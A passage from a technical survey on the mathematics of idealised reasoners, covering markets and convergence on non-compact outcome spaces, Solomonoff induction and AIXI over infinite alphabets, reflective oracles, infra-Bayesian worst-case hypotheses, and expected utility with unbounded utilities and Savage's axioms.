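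The other difficulty is conditioning, because a history of real numbers usually has probability zero. Kosoy therefore requires a convex set of distributions for each history. The sets must contain the model's conditional distributions except on null sets, and the map from histories to sets must have a closed graph. Many choices of sets meet these conditions, including the set of all distributions, for which convergence is trivial. When the observations are points in a closed, bounded region of Euclidean space, Kosoy takes limits over ever smaller balls around the history. The choice of distance then resolves the ambiguity, as it does in Bungert and Wacker's treatment of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

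Kosoy's guarantee is weaker than the one for Bayesian forecasters whose prior gives the true distribution positive probability. The Bayesian forecasts converge in total variation, which covers predictions about the arbitrarily distant future. Kosoy's forecasts converge in a metric that gives less weight to later observations, so they become reliable only over a time span chosen in advance.

### A market on the integers

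These results require compactness. Suppose the outcome is a positive integer and the deductive process never rules any out. A trader buys a portfolio that, if the outcome is n, pays μ({1, …, n − 1}), the probability the market gives to numbers below n. This trader is continuous, because a small change in μ changes all the payments only slightly.

The portfolio costs its expected payment, which is the probability that, of two independent draws from μ, the second is smaller than the first. By symmetry, this is at most 1/2. But the payment approaches 1 as the outcome n grows, because the numbers below n come to include almost all of the probability. For example, if μ gives each n probability 2^−n, the portfolio costs 1/3 and pays about 0.998 when the outcome is 10. Whatever μ is, the cost is at least 1/2 below the limit of the payments, so no measure clears the market even approximately.

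The larger-integer game has no equilibrium for the same reason. In both cases, an equilibrium exists if there is a largest integer N. The only measure that clears the market then gives N probability 1, and the portfolio pays nothing.

The failure to clear on a single day doesn't by itself show that a trader can exploit the market over time. But a modified trader can. Let t be the probability the market gives to the actual outcome or anything larger. On day n, the trader buys a portfolio that pays

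n × max(0, 1 − n2ⁿt).

This portfolio pays only if t is below 1/(n2ⁿ), and the market gives such outcomes a total probability below 1/(n2ⁿ). It never pays more than n dollars, so it costs less than 2^−n dollars, and the trader spends less than a dollar over all days. But for large enough outcomes, t is close to 0 and the payment on day n is close to n dollars. The trader exploits every market on the integers, so Kosoy's theorem is false on the integers, even for one trader.

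These gains may occur only in ever larger outcomes. If the market puts all its probability on the number n on day n, this trader's gains are finite in each outcome, but no single bound holds for all outcomes. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a weaker criterion, applied to each outcome separately, can be met on the integers.

Adding a point at infinity makes the space compact, but the first trader is then no longer continuous. For the portfolio's payment to be continuous in the outcome, its payment at infinity must equal the total probability of the integers. This payment at infinity is 1 when the market is certain that the outcome is any integer m. As m grows, these measures converge to certainty that the outcome is infinity, for which the payment at infinity is 0. Certainty of infinity clears this trader's market, but it gives every integer probability zero.

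### Non-compact spaces and continuous time

Recent work in this area still assumes compactness. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses a lemma that if A and B are compact Polish spaces and f(a, b) is continuous, then the maximum of f over a is continuous in b. The lemma fails if a can be any nonnegative number. The function f(a, b) = min(1, ab) is continuous, but its least upper bound over a is 1 for every positive b and 0 for b = 0.

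Limiting the prices can partly replace compactness. Suppose the market on the integers may use only measures that give outcomes of m or more a probability of at most 1/m, for every m. These measures form a compact convex set, so the fixed-point argument gives a measure μ that maximizes the expected payment of the trader's portfolio over the set. For the first trader, μ gives outcomes of m or more probability exactly 1/m. The portfolio then costs about 0.36 and pays 1 − 1/n, so the trader loses money if the outcome is 1 and gains otherwise. The trader can't expect a profit under any allowed measure, but this is much weaker than guaranteeing that no outcome gives the trader a profit.

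No continuous-time version of logical induction appears to exist. Levine's survey from September 2026 still describes prices that change from day to day. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) studies betting games with general sets of outcomes and possibly infinitely many rounds, but play still proceeds in discrete rounds.

Daily steps are enough for logical sentences, because proofs arrive one at a time. Continuous time would matter for a forecaster that receives a continuous signal. The existing constructions set each day's prices after all the earlier ones, which doesn't carry over to continuous time because there is no next moment. One could instead look for a fixed point among whole price paths. The set of all paths is compact if convergence means convergence at each moment, but a trader's total profit is an integral over time and need not be continuous under that kind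 of convergence. Uniform convergence makes such integrals continuous over a finite period, but compactness then requires a common limit on how quickly prices can change, and a market under that limit may be unable to react when a proof or observation suddenly settles a question.

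## Universal induction, AIXI and infra-Bayesian learning

Logical induction combines all efficient traders into one firm. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a similar way to predict sequences, using a weighted average of the predictions of all programs. The main inequality behind Solomonoff induction does not depend on how many values an observation can take, so much of the theory extends from bits to integers and real numbers. Finiteness matters more when the predictor also has to act.

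### A mixture of all programs

Take a countable list of probability distributions μ₁, μ₂, … over infinite bit sequences, and let μᵢ(x) be the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x. Give each distribution a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that sum to at most 1. The mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

After seeing x, the Bayesian mixture ξ assigns probability ξ(xb)/ξ(x) to the next bit being b. Solomonoff induction takes this mixture over a list of all programs, usually with weight 2^−K for a hypothesis whose shortest description has K bits.

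No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i and x, a property called dominance. If a predictor's loss on each bit is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then its total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that dominance implies the mixture's loss never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than log(1/wᵢ), on any sequence. For a hypothesis with weight 2^−100, the difference is at most 100 bits.

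Prediction error is also bounded when the data come from a distribution μ in the list, with weight w. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter adds up the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every symbol at every step, and proves that the expected total is at most ln(1/w). The proof splits the expected extra log loss into one term per step and shows that each term is at least as large as that step's squared error. If w = 2^−100, the expected total is at most 69.3. A forecast that is wrong by more than 0.1 about the next bit adds at least 0.02, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 3,500.

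No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2, and the predictor will never learn that sequence. This result implies that no program can list exactly the computable distributions, since the mixture over such a list would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg traces the argument against a universal computable predictor to Hilary Putnam.

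Solomonoff and Leonid Levin therefore included programs that may stop producing output. Such a program defines a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. A program can list all of these semimeasures and approximate their mixture from below. But the mixture's predictions are ratios, and like some reflective oracles they are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, because the same argument applies again when more powerful kinds of computation are allowed.

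### Integers and real numbers

Dominance comes from dropping nonnegative terms, so it holds for any alphabet. Hutter's bound is ln(1/w) for every finite alphabet. We can't derive this from the binary case by writing each symbol as a block of bits, because the predictor would then receive part of a symbol before predicting the rest. Hutter expects the theorems to extend to countable and continuous alphabets but does not give a full proof. For a countable alphabet and a fixed list of distributions, the same proof works because its inequalities also hold for infinite sums.

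One new feature of universal mixtures over the integers is that they can lose probability when we encode the integers as bits. Suppose we encode each positive integer n as n ones followed by a zero. The infinite sequence 111… then encodes no integer, but a short program prints it, so the universal mixture over bits gives it positive probability. That probability is lost when we translate back to integers. A finite alphabet avoids this loss because it has a code in which every infinite bit sequence decodes to a sequence of symbols.

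For real-valued observations, dominance at exact values reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Dominance on events is still informative, since it requires ξ(A) ≥ wμ(A) for every measurable set A. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) expresses this in terms of densities for bit sequences. The distribution μ has a density relative to the mixture ξ, and that density never exceeds a constant, here 1/w. This condition does not involve the probability of an exact value.

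The error bound then follows by rounding. If we round each observation to k binary digits, the alphabet is finite or countable, and the expected extra log loss is at most ln(1/w) for every k. As k grows, this loss rises to its value for the exact data, so the same bound holds there. The measure of error has to change from squared differences between densities, which depend on the units, to total absolute differences, which Hutter credits a referee with observing do not. Half the expected sum of the squares of these total differences is also at most ln(1/w).

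A program can't read a whole real number, but it can use a name for the number, which is a function that, given n, returns a rational number within 2^−n of it. Kusum uses such names for predicted probabilities, and they work equally well for observations. A program must give equivalent results for every name of the same number. This rules out sharp thresholds, because no finite number of approximations to exactly 1/2 can show that the number is at least 1/2. For the same reason, no program can always find a number's first binary digit from its name.

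Computable metric spaces extend this approach beyond the real line. Such a space has a list of points that come arbitrarily close to every point in the space, and a program that calculates the distance between any two listed points to any accuracy. The open balls with rational radii around the listed points form a countable list. For a computable distribution, a program can approximate from below the probability of any finite union of these balls. It may not be able to approximate that probability from above, because a ball's edge can have positive probability. Dominance on finite unions of balls implies dominance on all measurable sets. A fully universal mixture would also need a counterpart to semimeasures, for programs that stop refining their probabilities.

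The set of hypotheses can also be uncountable. A coin's unknown bias θ can be any number in [0, 1], but only countably many values can have positive weight. Hutter uses a density over θ and replaces the weight of the true value with the weight of a small neighbourhood around it. After n observations, the data determine θ to within about 1/√n, so the neighbourhood shrinks at that rate. With d parameters and under smoothness conditions, this adds a term of (d/2) ln n to the error bound. For one parameter and a million observations, the term is about 6.9. If θ is computable, a mixture over programs avoids this growing term.

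### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that uses a universal mixture of environments to choose its actions. At each step t it takes an action and receives a percept, consisting of an observation and a reward r_t. An environment specifies the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action. The mixture includes all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected value of γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …, where the discounts γ_t have a finite sum. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

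| Part | Usual assumption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Finitely many | There may be no best action |
| Percepts | Finitely many | A best policy still exists if the other assumptions hold |
| Rewards | Bounded | The expected total may be infinite or undefined |
| Time | A last step, or discounts with a finite sum | Waiting may always be better |

A policy picks one of finitely many actions for each of countably many histories, so the set of policies is compact. Discounting makes the expected reward continuous in the policy, so an optimal policy exists. This holds even if there are countably many percepts, because with finitely many actions, a finite set of percepts covers almost all of the probability at each step.

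With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one, as when action n gives reward 1 − 1/n. Near-optimal policies still exist, because bounded rewards have a least upper bound and some policy comes within any ε > 0 of it. The agent can also choose its actions one step at a time. If its action at step t lowers the best achievable total by at most ε/2^t, its losses add up to at most ε.

A compact set of actions doesn't guarantee that AIXI has an optimal action. Suppose an action is a number a in [0, 1], and the environment reads approximations to a until it can confirm that a is below 1, then gives reward a. It never responds to a = 1, so the agent can get a reward arbitrarily close to 1 but never exactly 1. If an environment always responds, its expected reward is a continuous function of a and so has a maximum, but AIXI's mixture has to include programs that don't always respond.

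Accepting a near-optimal policy also makes the agent easier to compute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is not limit-computable, but a version within ε of optimal is. The near-optimal agent doesn't have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value.

### Other utilities and interrupted histories

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history, and prove by compactness that an optimal policy exists. Their example of why continuity matters is an agent with two actions. If it first takes action 1 at step t, it receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent should take action 1 eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, much as in the procrastination paradox, so no optimal policy exists.

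They also have to assign a value to the missing probability in a semimeasure. One interpretation is that the history ends, perhaps because the agent dies. Another is that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what happens next. Under the second interpretation, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions that assign the missing probability to continuations in different ways, and Wyeth and Hutter use the lowest expected utility over that set.

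The choice of interpretation can change which policy is best. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Choosing 2 stops the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives, and the discount at step t is 2^−t. If stopping is interpreted as death, always choosing 1 has value 1 and always choosing 2 has value 2/3. Under the second interpretation, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, since 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. Always choosing 2 then has value 4/3, so it is the better policy.

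The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The worst-case value does have a computational advantage. If the utility is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, a program can also approximate the optimal worst-case value from below, but not always the optimal value under the death interpretation.

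### Why computable utilities are bounded on binary histories

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) treats a utility function as computable if programs can compute upper and lower bounds on a history's utility from its prefixes, and these bounds converge to the utility as the prefixes get longer. Any such function is continuous, because once the bounds for a prefix are within ε of each other, all histories that begin with that prefix have utilities within ε of each other.

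If the function is defined on every infinite binary history, it is also bounded. Because the function is computable, each history has a finite prefix that gives upper and lower bounds differing by less than 1. The prefixes whose bounds are not yet that close form a tree. If this tree were infinite, it would contain an infinite path, because each prefix has only two one-bit extensions. The bounds along that path would never come within 1 of each other, which contradicts computability. The tree is therefore finite, so finitely many prefixes with close bounds cover all histories. The largest of their upper bounds and the smallest of their lower bounds then hold for every history.

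The argument works for any finite alphabet but fails for a countably infinite one, where a finite-depth tree can have infinitely many branches. For example, if percepts are natural numbers and the utility is the first percept, a program can compute the utility after reading one symbol, but the utility is unbounded. Translating the percepts into bits does not help. If n is written as n ones followed by a zero, the utility is the number of ones before the first zero, and no finite value at 111… makes that function continuous.

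### De Blanc's theorem

Unbounded utilities can make expected utility infinite under a universal prior because some short programs produce enormous numbers. Suppose the utility is the first percept and a hypothesis with a K-bit description has probability 2^−K. Describing 2^k takes about 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant, so the percept 2^k has probability at least c/k² for some fixed c > 0. It contributes at least c2^k/k² to the expected utility, and these contributions grow without limit as k increases. The St Petersburg gamble, which the next section covers, also has an infinite expectation, but its probabilities are specified in the problem rather than derived from a prior over all programs.

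De Blanc proves that the problem arises for every policy, under four premises:

1. Time is discrete, and actions and percepts are natural numbers.
2. Every computable environment has positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code.
3. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts.
4. Utility is computably unbounded from above. A program can find finite prefixes that guarantee utility above any given number.

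The expected utility of any policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, it is undefined.

The proof defines B(n) as the largest number output by any of the first n programs. This function exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that outputs a number m, one can construct an environment that repeats the percepts seen so far and then, whatever the agent does, produces percepts that guarantee utility of at least m. The reciprocal of the lower bound on this environment's probability is computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. Further evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit all past percepts and Bayes' rule never makes them less probable.

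A finite set of percepts does not prevent this. On binary histories, let the utility be the number of ones before the first zero, or 0 if there is no zero. This function is discontinuous at 111…, so it is not computable in de Blanc's sense, but it still satisfies premise 4. The compactness argument rules the problem out only if the utility is computable on all binary histories.

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) had already shown that a computable utility function of a single natural number has convergent expectations only if it is bounded. The other options are to consider fewer environments, let utility depend on more than percepts, or use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example of an uncomputable one is the length of the shortest program for the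 percept sequence. It is unbounded but has a finite expectation under de Blanc's sample prior, which gives program i a weight of about 2^−i. The example fails if the weight is 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest description of i, because the sum of K × 2^−K over all natural numbers i is infinite.

### Universal prediction with reflective oracles

Putnam's argument also applies to predictors with access to any deterministic oracle, but reflective oracles avoid it by randomising their answers. Kusum fixes a reflective oracle and uses a predictor that dominates every hypothesis computable with that oracle. The predictor's own forecasts are also computable with the oracle, so any computable rule for modifying them gives another hypothesis that the predictor dominates.

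Kusum applies this to incomplete models, such as the rule that every second bit repeats the one before it. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's ordinary mixture can fail to learn this rule if someone uses its predictions to choose the other bits. Rescaling the predictions to sum to 1 solves the problem for deterministic rules, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that rescaling preserves dominance. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the rescaled mixture also learns probabilistic rules.

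Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns both kinds. A model gives computable lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1, and these can depend on the history. Let d_t be the distance from the forecast at step t to the allowed interval. If the true distribution respects the limits, then

2 × E(d₁² + d₂² + …) ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length of the shortest description of the limits and C is a constant. The rest of the process need not be computable.

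To prove this, Kusum moves each forecast to the nearest point in the allowed interval. The corrected forecasts define a new hypothesis that the original predictor dominates, so the new hypothesis has a bounded advantage in log loss. A correction of size d_t gives an expected advantage of at least 2d_t², so the expected sum of the squared corrections is finite. Moving to the nearest point is continuous, so a program can compute it using approximations.

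The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. For example, suppose forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7 are weighted, with less weight on those near the endpoints. If their total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of ones approaches that interval. These proofs are for bits, and Kusum notes that the results extend to finite alphabets. They don't extend directly to the integers, where no reflective oracle can give every program a probability distribution over its outputs.

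Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to study several AIXI-like agents that don't know the game or each other's strategies. Each agent uses Thompson sampling, meaning it picks a hypothesis at random according to the hypothesis's current probability and acts optimally for it for a while. In any computable game, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. They also construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* obtained this result independently.

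### Worst cases over sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the environment. In the theory's basic form, a hypothesis is a closed convex set C of probability distributions on a compact metric space X. The value of a continuous payoff f is its lowest expected value over the distributions in C.

For example, Kosoy describes a sensor with readings 0, 1 and 2 that gives a uniformly random reading with probability 0.3 and otherwise reports the true state. The model contains every distribution in which each reading has probability at least 0.1. If the readings give rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the value is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 6) + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. With more than ten readings, they can't all have probability 0.1, but the model still makes sense if we specify how the noise is distributed and leave the other 70% of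 the probability unrestricted.

The worst case exists because C is a closed subset of a compact set of distributions. C is therefore compact, and the expected value of a continuous payoff reaches a minimum on it. A minimum may not exist for distributions on the positive integers. If C contains every such distribution and the payoff at n is 1/n, the greatest lower bound of the expected payoff is 0, but no distribution attains it.

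Compactness also lets us describe a hypothesis solely by the worst-case values it assigns to continuous payoffs. On a compact space, these values determine the closed convex set C, and any rule for assigning values that satisfies a few simple conditions comes from such a set. On the integers, some of these rules correspond only to distributions that are finitely but not countably additive. One example assigns each bounded payoff its limit inferior as n tends to infinity.

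A third use is to exchange the order of choices. If an agent and an adversary choose from compact convex sets and the expected payoff is continuous and linear in each choice, the agent's best guaranteed payoff is the same whether it commits first or second. This equality fails in the larger-integer game, where the winner receives 1 from the loser. The agent can guarantee no more than −1 if it commits to a distribution first, but can get arbitrarily close to 1 if it commits second.

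Updating requires a more general kind of hypothesis. A worst-case agent plans by considering its payoff over all possible observations together, so to stay consistent with that plan after an observation, it has to remember the payoff it expected in the cases that did not happen. Each element of the set therefore becomes a pair (λμ, b), where λ is the probability of the observation, μ is the distribution given that observation, and b is the expected payoff from the other cases. The value of f is the minimum of λE_μ(f) + b over these pairs. Conditioning on null events is still a problem, because if the observation is an exact real number with probability zero under every distribution, λ is always 0 and f has no effect on the value.

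### Which learning guarantees need finite sets

Kosoy's convergence theorem for incomplete models is simplest when there are finitely many possible observations, because each history then has a smallest suitable set of conditional distributions. Kosoy constructs this set by taking every distribution in the model that gives the history positive probability, conditioning it on the history, and then taking the closure of the resulting set. For real-valued observations, limits over small balls can replace this construction.

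The theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate. Kusum's bound gives a rate for the narrower case of computable limits on the next bit. The bound grows with the length of the model's description, so no single value applies to all models. With N models of equal weight, the corresponding term is ln N. Infinitely many models can't have equal positive weights, so a common rate requires some other restriction, such as finitely many parameters in a bounded region.

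An agent that acts also needs to limit its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best worst-case value it could have achieved if it had known the correct hypothesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* derives regret bounds for two cases. In the first, rewards depend linearly on finitely many unknown parameters, and the set of actions can be infinite. The second is tabular reinforcement learning, which has finitely many states and actions. Tabular bounds grow with the number of states, so they eventually become useless as a continuous state space is divided into ever smaller cells, unless a further assumption such as smoothness lets the agent apply what it learns in one cell to neighbouring cells.

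## Expected utility with infinite lotteries and infinite states

AIXI and de Blanc's theorem both assume that an agent ranks its options by expected utility. The usual justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives this rule from axioms about preferences but covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Natural extensions to infinite lotteries lead to contradictions if utility is unbounded. Theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey require infinitely many events, because they derive probabilities from preferences and use events of arbitrarily small probability to measure those probabilities.

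### Four axioms for finite lotteries

A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M gives lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences over all lotteries with finitely many outcomes:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
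3. Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse than M. Both mixtures give L and N positive probability.
4. Independence: L is better than M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is better than pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every positive p.

The axioms imply that outcomes have utilities, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To prove this, take the best and worst outcomes in a lottery. By continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the gamble's probability of the best outcome. By independence, we can replace each outcome with its gamble, one at a time. After finitely many replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total probability of the best one is the lottery's expected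 utility.

An infinite lottery may have no best outcome, and swapping its outcomes one at a time would never finish. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows how little the axioms imply about such lotteries. In a simple version of its example, the agent chooses among finite lotteries, one infinite lottery G, and mixtures of these, and it prefers options with a larger share of G. These preferences satisfy all four axioms. Yet the agent prefers G to every outcome, even though it is indifferent between the outcomes and G always delivers one of them. With the axiom of choice, the example extends to all countable lotteries.

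Dominance excludes such agents. It requires that replacing a lottery's outcomes with equally good ones leaves the lottery equally good, and that replacing some of them with better ones improves it, even when the lottery has infinitely many outcomes.

### The St Petersburg gamble

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n dollars if this takes n tosses. Each possible prize adds 2^−n × 2^n = 1 dollar to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite.

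Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a bidder called Lin who values money linearly and respects dominance. A version of the St. Petersburg gamble that pays nothing after the nth toss is worth n dollars to her. The full gamble is better than every such version, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But a sure prize worth more than every finite sum would be better than the gamble, because the gamble always pays a finite sum. So no sure prize is exactly as good as the gamble, and adding infinite numbers to the utility scale doesn't change this.

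Given dominance, continuity over countable lotteries implies that utility is bounded. Suppose an agent satisfies dominance and all four axioms for countable lotteries, but its utility has no upper bound. Choose outcomes a and b with utilities 0 and 1, and outcomes x₁, x₂, … where xₙ has utility at least 2^n. Let S give xₙ with probability 2^−n, and let Sₙ be the same lottery with a in place of every outcome after xₙ. Sₙ is finite and has utility at least n. S is better than every Sₙ, so it is better than b, which is better than a.

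Continuity now requires some p > 0 for which pS + (1 − p)a is worse than b. But this mixture is better than pSₙ + (1 − p)a, whose utility is at least pn. When n > 1/p, pn is greater than the utility of b, so no such p exists. The same argument with the preferences reversed shows that utility has a lower bound.

A stronger form of continuity also implies that utility is bounded, without using infinite lotteries. It requires that any sufficiently small change in the probabilities, as measured by total variation, preserves a strict preference. If utility is unbounded, then for each n there is a gamble that gives an outcome of utility n or more with probability 1/n, and a otherwise. Each of these gambles is at least as good as b, but they converge to the certainty of a, which is worse than b.

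### Contradictions from countable mixtures

Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming continuity, completeness, transitivity or a utility function. The proof has three premises:

1. Antisymmetry: no lottery is both better and worse than another.
2. Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that each xₙ is worse than a fair coin toss between x₀ and xₙ₊₁.
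3. Countable independence (which Christiano calls dominance): if each of countably many lotteries is worse than its replacement, then any mixture of them is worse than the same mixture of the replacements.

Let X = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + …, and suppose we replace each xₙ with a fair toss between x₀ and xₙ₊₁. Every replacement is an improvement, so by countable independence the new lottery is better than X. But the new lottery gives x₀ with probability ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, x₁ with probability ¼, x₂ with probability ⅛, and so on. The new lottery is therefore X, so X is better than itself. If the sequence of outcomes stopped at some x_N, that outcome would have no better replacement and the proof would fail.

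When outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, a much weaker premise can replace countable independence: a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Consider a lottery over outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. The outcomes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to expected utility. If we group the outcomes in pairs, starting with the first, the lottery is a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than an outcome of utility 0. If we leave the first outcome alone and pair the rest in order, it is a mixture of lotteries that are all better than that outcome. The premise then implies that the lottery is both worse and better than the same outcome, which is a contradiction.

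Russell and Isaacs use a version of countable independence that also covers equally good lotteries. It rules out any lottery X that is better than all its outcomes. X is a mixture of those outcomes and also a mixture of copies of X. Each copy is better than the outcome it replaces, so countable independence would make X better than itself.

They defend the principle by showing what Lin loses without it. Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket to another, independent St Petersburg gamble plus $100. The trip costs $50, which still leaves her $50 better off, so she goes. On arrival, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum to her, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won. Planning ahead avoids this loss, but in a variant,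 she pays $50 to avoid finding out what her own ticket has won if she plans ahead.

### Which premise to give up

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, but notes that people may not be free to reject their own preferences. The philosopher Vann McGee objects that bounded utility implies we should give up a thousand years of happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find this objection hard to dismiss and say they are unsure what to think.

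Their principle is compatible with giving up continuity, so it doesn't strictly require bounded real utilities. Suppose Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to any chance of visiting a park. Two bounded numbers can represent her preferences, with the second used only to break ties. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when they can be represented by sequences of bounded numbers, with each number used only to break ties in the earlier ones. The sequences can be infinitely long, but they must have a first entry. For example, an agent can prioritize each day's happiness over the next day's, forever, but it can't prioritize each next day's happiness over the day before's.

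Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne instead deny that rational agents must avoid dominated options in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs reply that one argument for this view applies only when every strategy is dominated, a problem the next section covers, whereas Lin could have stayed at home. Another argument for the view treats a person's later self as a separate player whom the earlier self can't control. If that excuses Lin, it also excuses agents who violate the ordinary independence axiom and lose money in finite cases.

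Meacham gives up completeness, using a related result about unbounded utilities by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Christiano's proofs don't assume completeness, so leaving infinite gambles unranked avoids the contradiction only if countable independence fails as well. Ignoring small probabilities violates even the finite version of independence.

Several commenters on Christiano's post would restrict the lotteries. One proposal allows unbounded utilities but admits only lotteries whose expected utility converges. Mixing two such lotteries, or conditioning one on an event of positive probability, still gives a lottery whose expected utility converges. But the expected utility of a countable mixture can diverge, as it does for the St Petersburg gamble, which is a mixture of fixed payments. Christiano replies that people's actual beliefs, for instance about the number of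 happy people in the universe, seem to have divergent expectations too. De Blanc's theorem gives a similar result for universal priors. Christiano thinks the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utilities is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

### Savage's infinitely divisible events

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given. Savage's theorem, published in 1954, derives them from preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. An event is a set of states, and it counts as null if the agent doesn't care what happens in it. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state six axioms:

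| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences are complete and transitive |
| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences on an event, changing those shared consequences doesn't affect the preference between the acts |
| P3 | Replacing one consequence with a better one throughout a non-null event improves the act |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize |
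| P5 | Some consequence is better than another |
| P6 | If f is better than g, then for any consequence, one can divide the states into finitely many events such that giving f or g that consequence on any one of them leaves f better |

P6 excludes finite state spaces. By P5, a finite space has at least one non-null state s. Let f pay a dollar in s and nothing elsewhere, and let g pay nothing anywhere, so that f is better. Every partition of the states has an event containing s. If we change f to pay nothing on that event, it becomes identical to g and is no longer better, which violates P6.

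Savage uses this divisibility twice. First, it lets us divide the states into 2^n equally likely events for any n. The number of these events needed to match an event A gives the probability of A to within 2^−n, so preferences determine a unique probability. Second, it ensures that every event has subevents of every smaller probability. Every finite lottery can therefore be matched by an act that gives the same consequences with the same probabilities, so we can get utilities from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

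In a finite space, P1 to P5 don't guarantee that a suitable probability exists. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five states in 1959. Their ordering of events is complete and transitive, and adding the same states to two events never changes which is more likely. It includes these four comparisons:

| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| d | a or c |
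| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d | b or e |

Each column contains a, c and d twice and b and e once, so the probabilities in the two columns would have equal sums, even though each entry on the left should be less probable than the one on its right. When a suitable probability exists, it may not be unique. If the two states are rain and sun, and we know only that the agent thinks rain is more likely, any probability of rain above ½ fits.

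Abdellaoui and Wakker weaken P6 to allow some finite state spaces. They rule out infinite sequences of disjoint, equally likely, non-null events. They also require that if improving an act throughout an event changes it from worse than another act g to better than g, then improving it on some part of that event makes it exactly as good as g. A space of n equally likely states meets both conditions when there are two prizes. If the states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second condition fails, because no part of the first state has probability 0.3. Economists often instead use finitely many states with a rich set of consequences, such as lotteries, and find the probabilities by varying the prizes.

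### Bounded utility and finite additivity

Savage has a seventh axiom for acts with infinitely many consequences: if f is at least as good as every consequence that g can have, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least", and when we compare the acts only on the states in some event.

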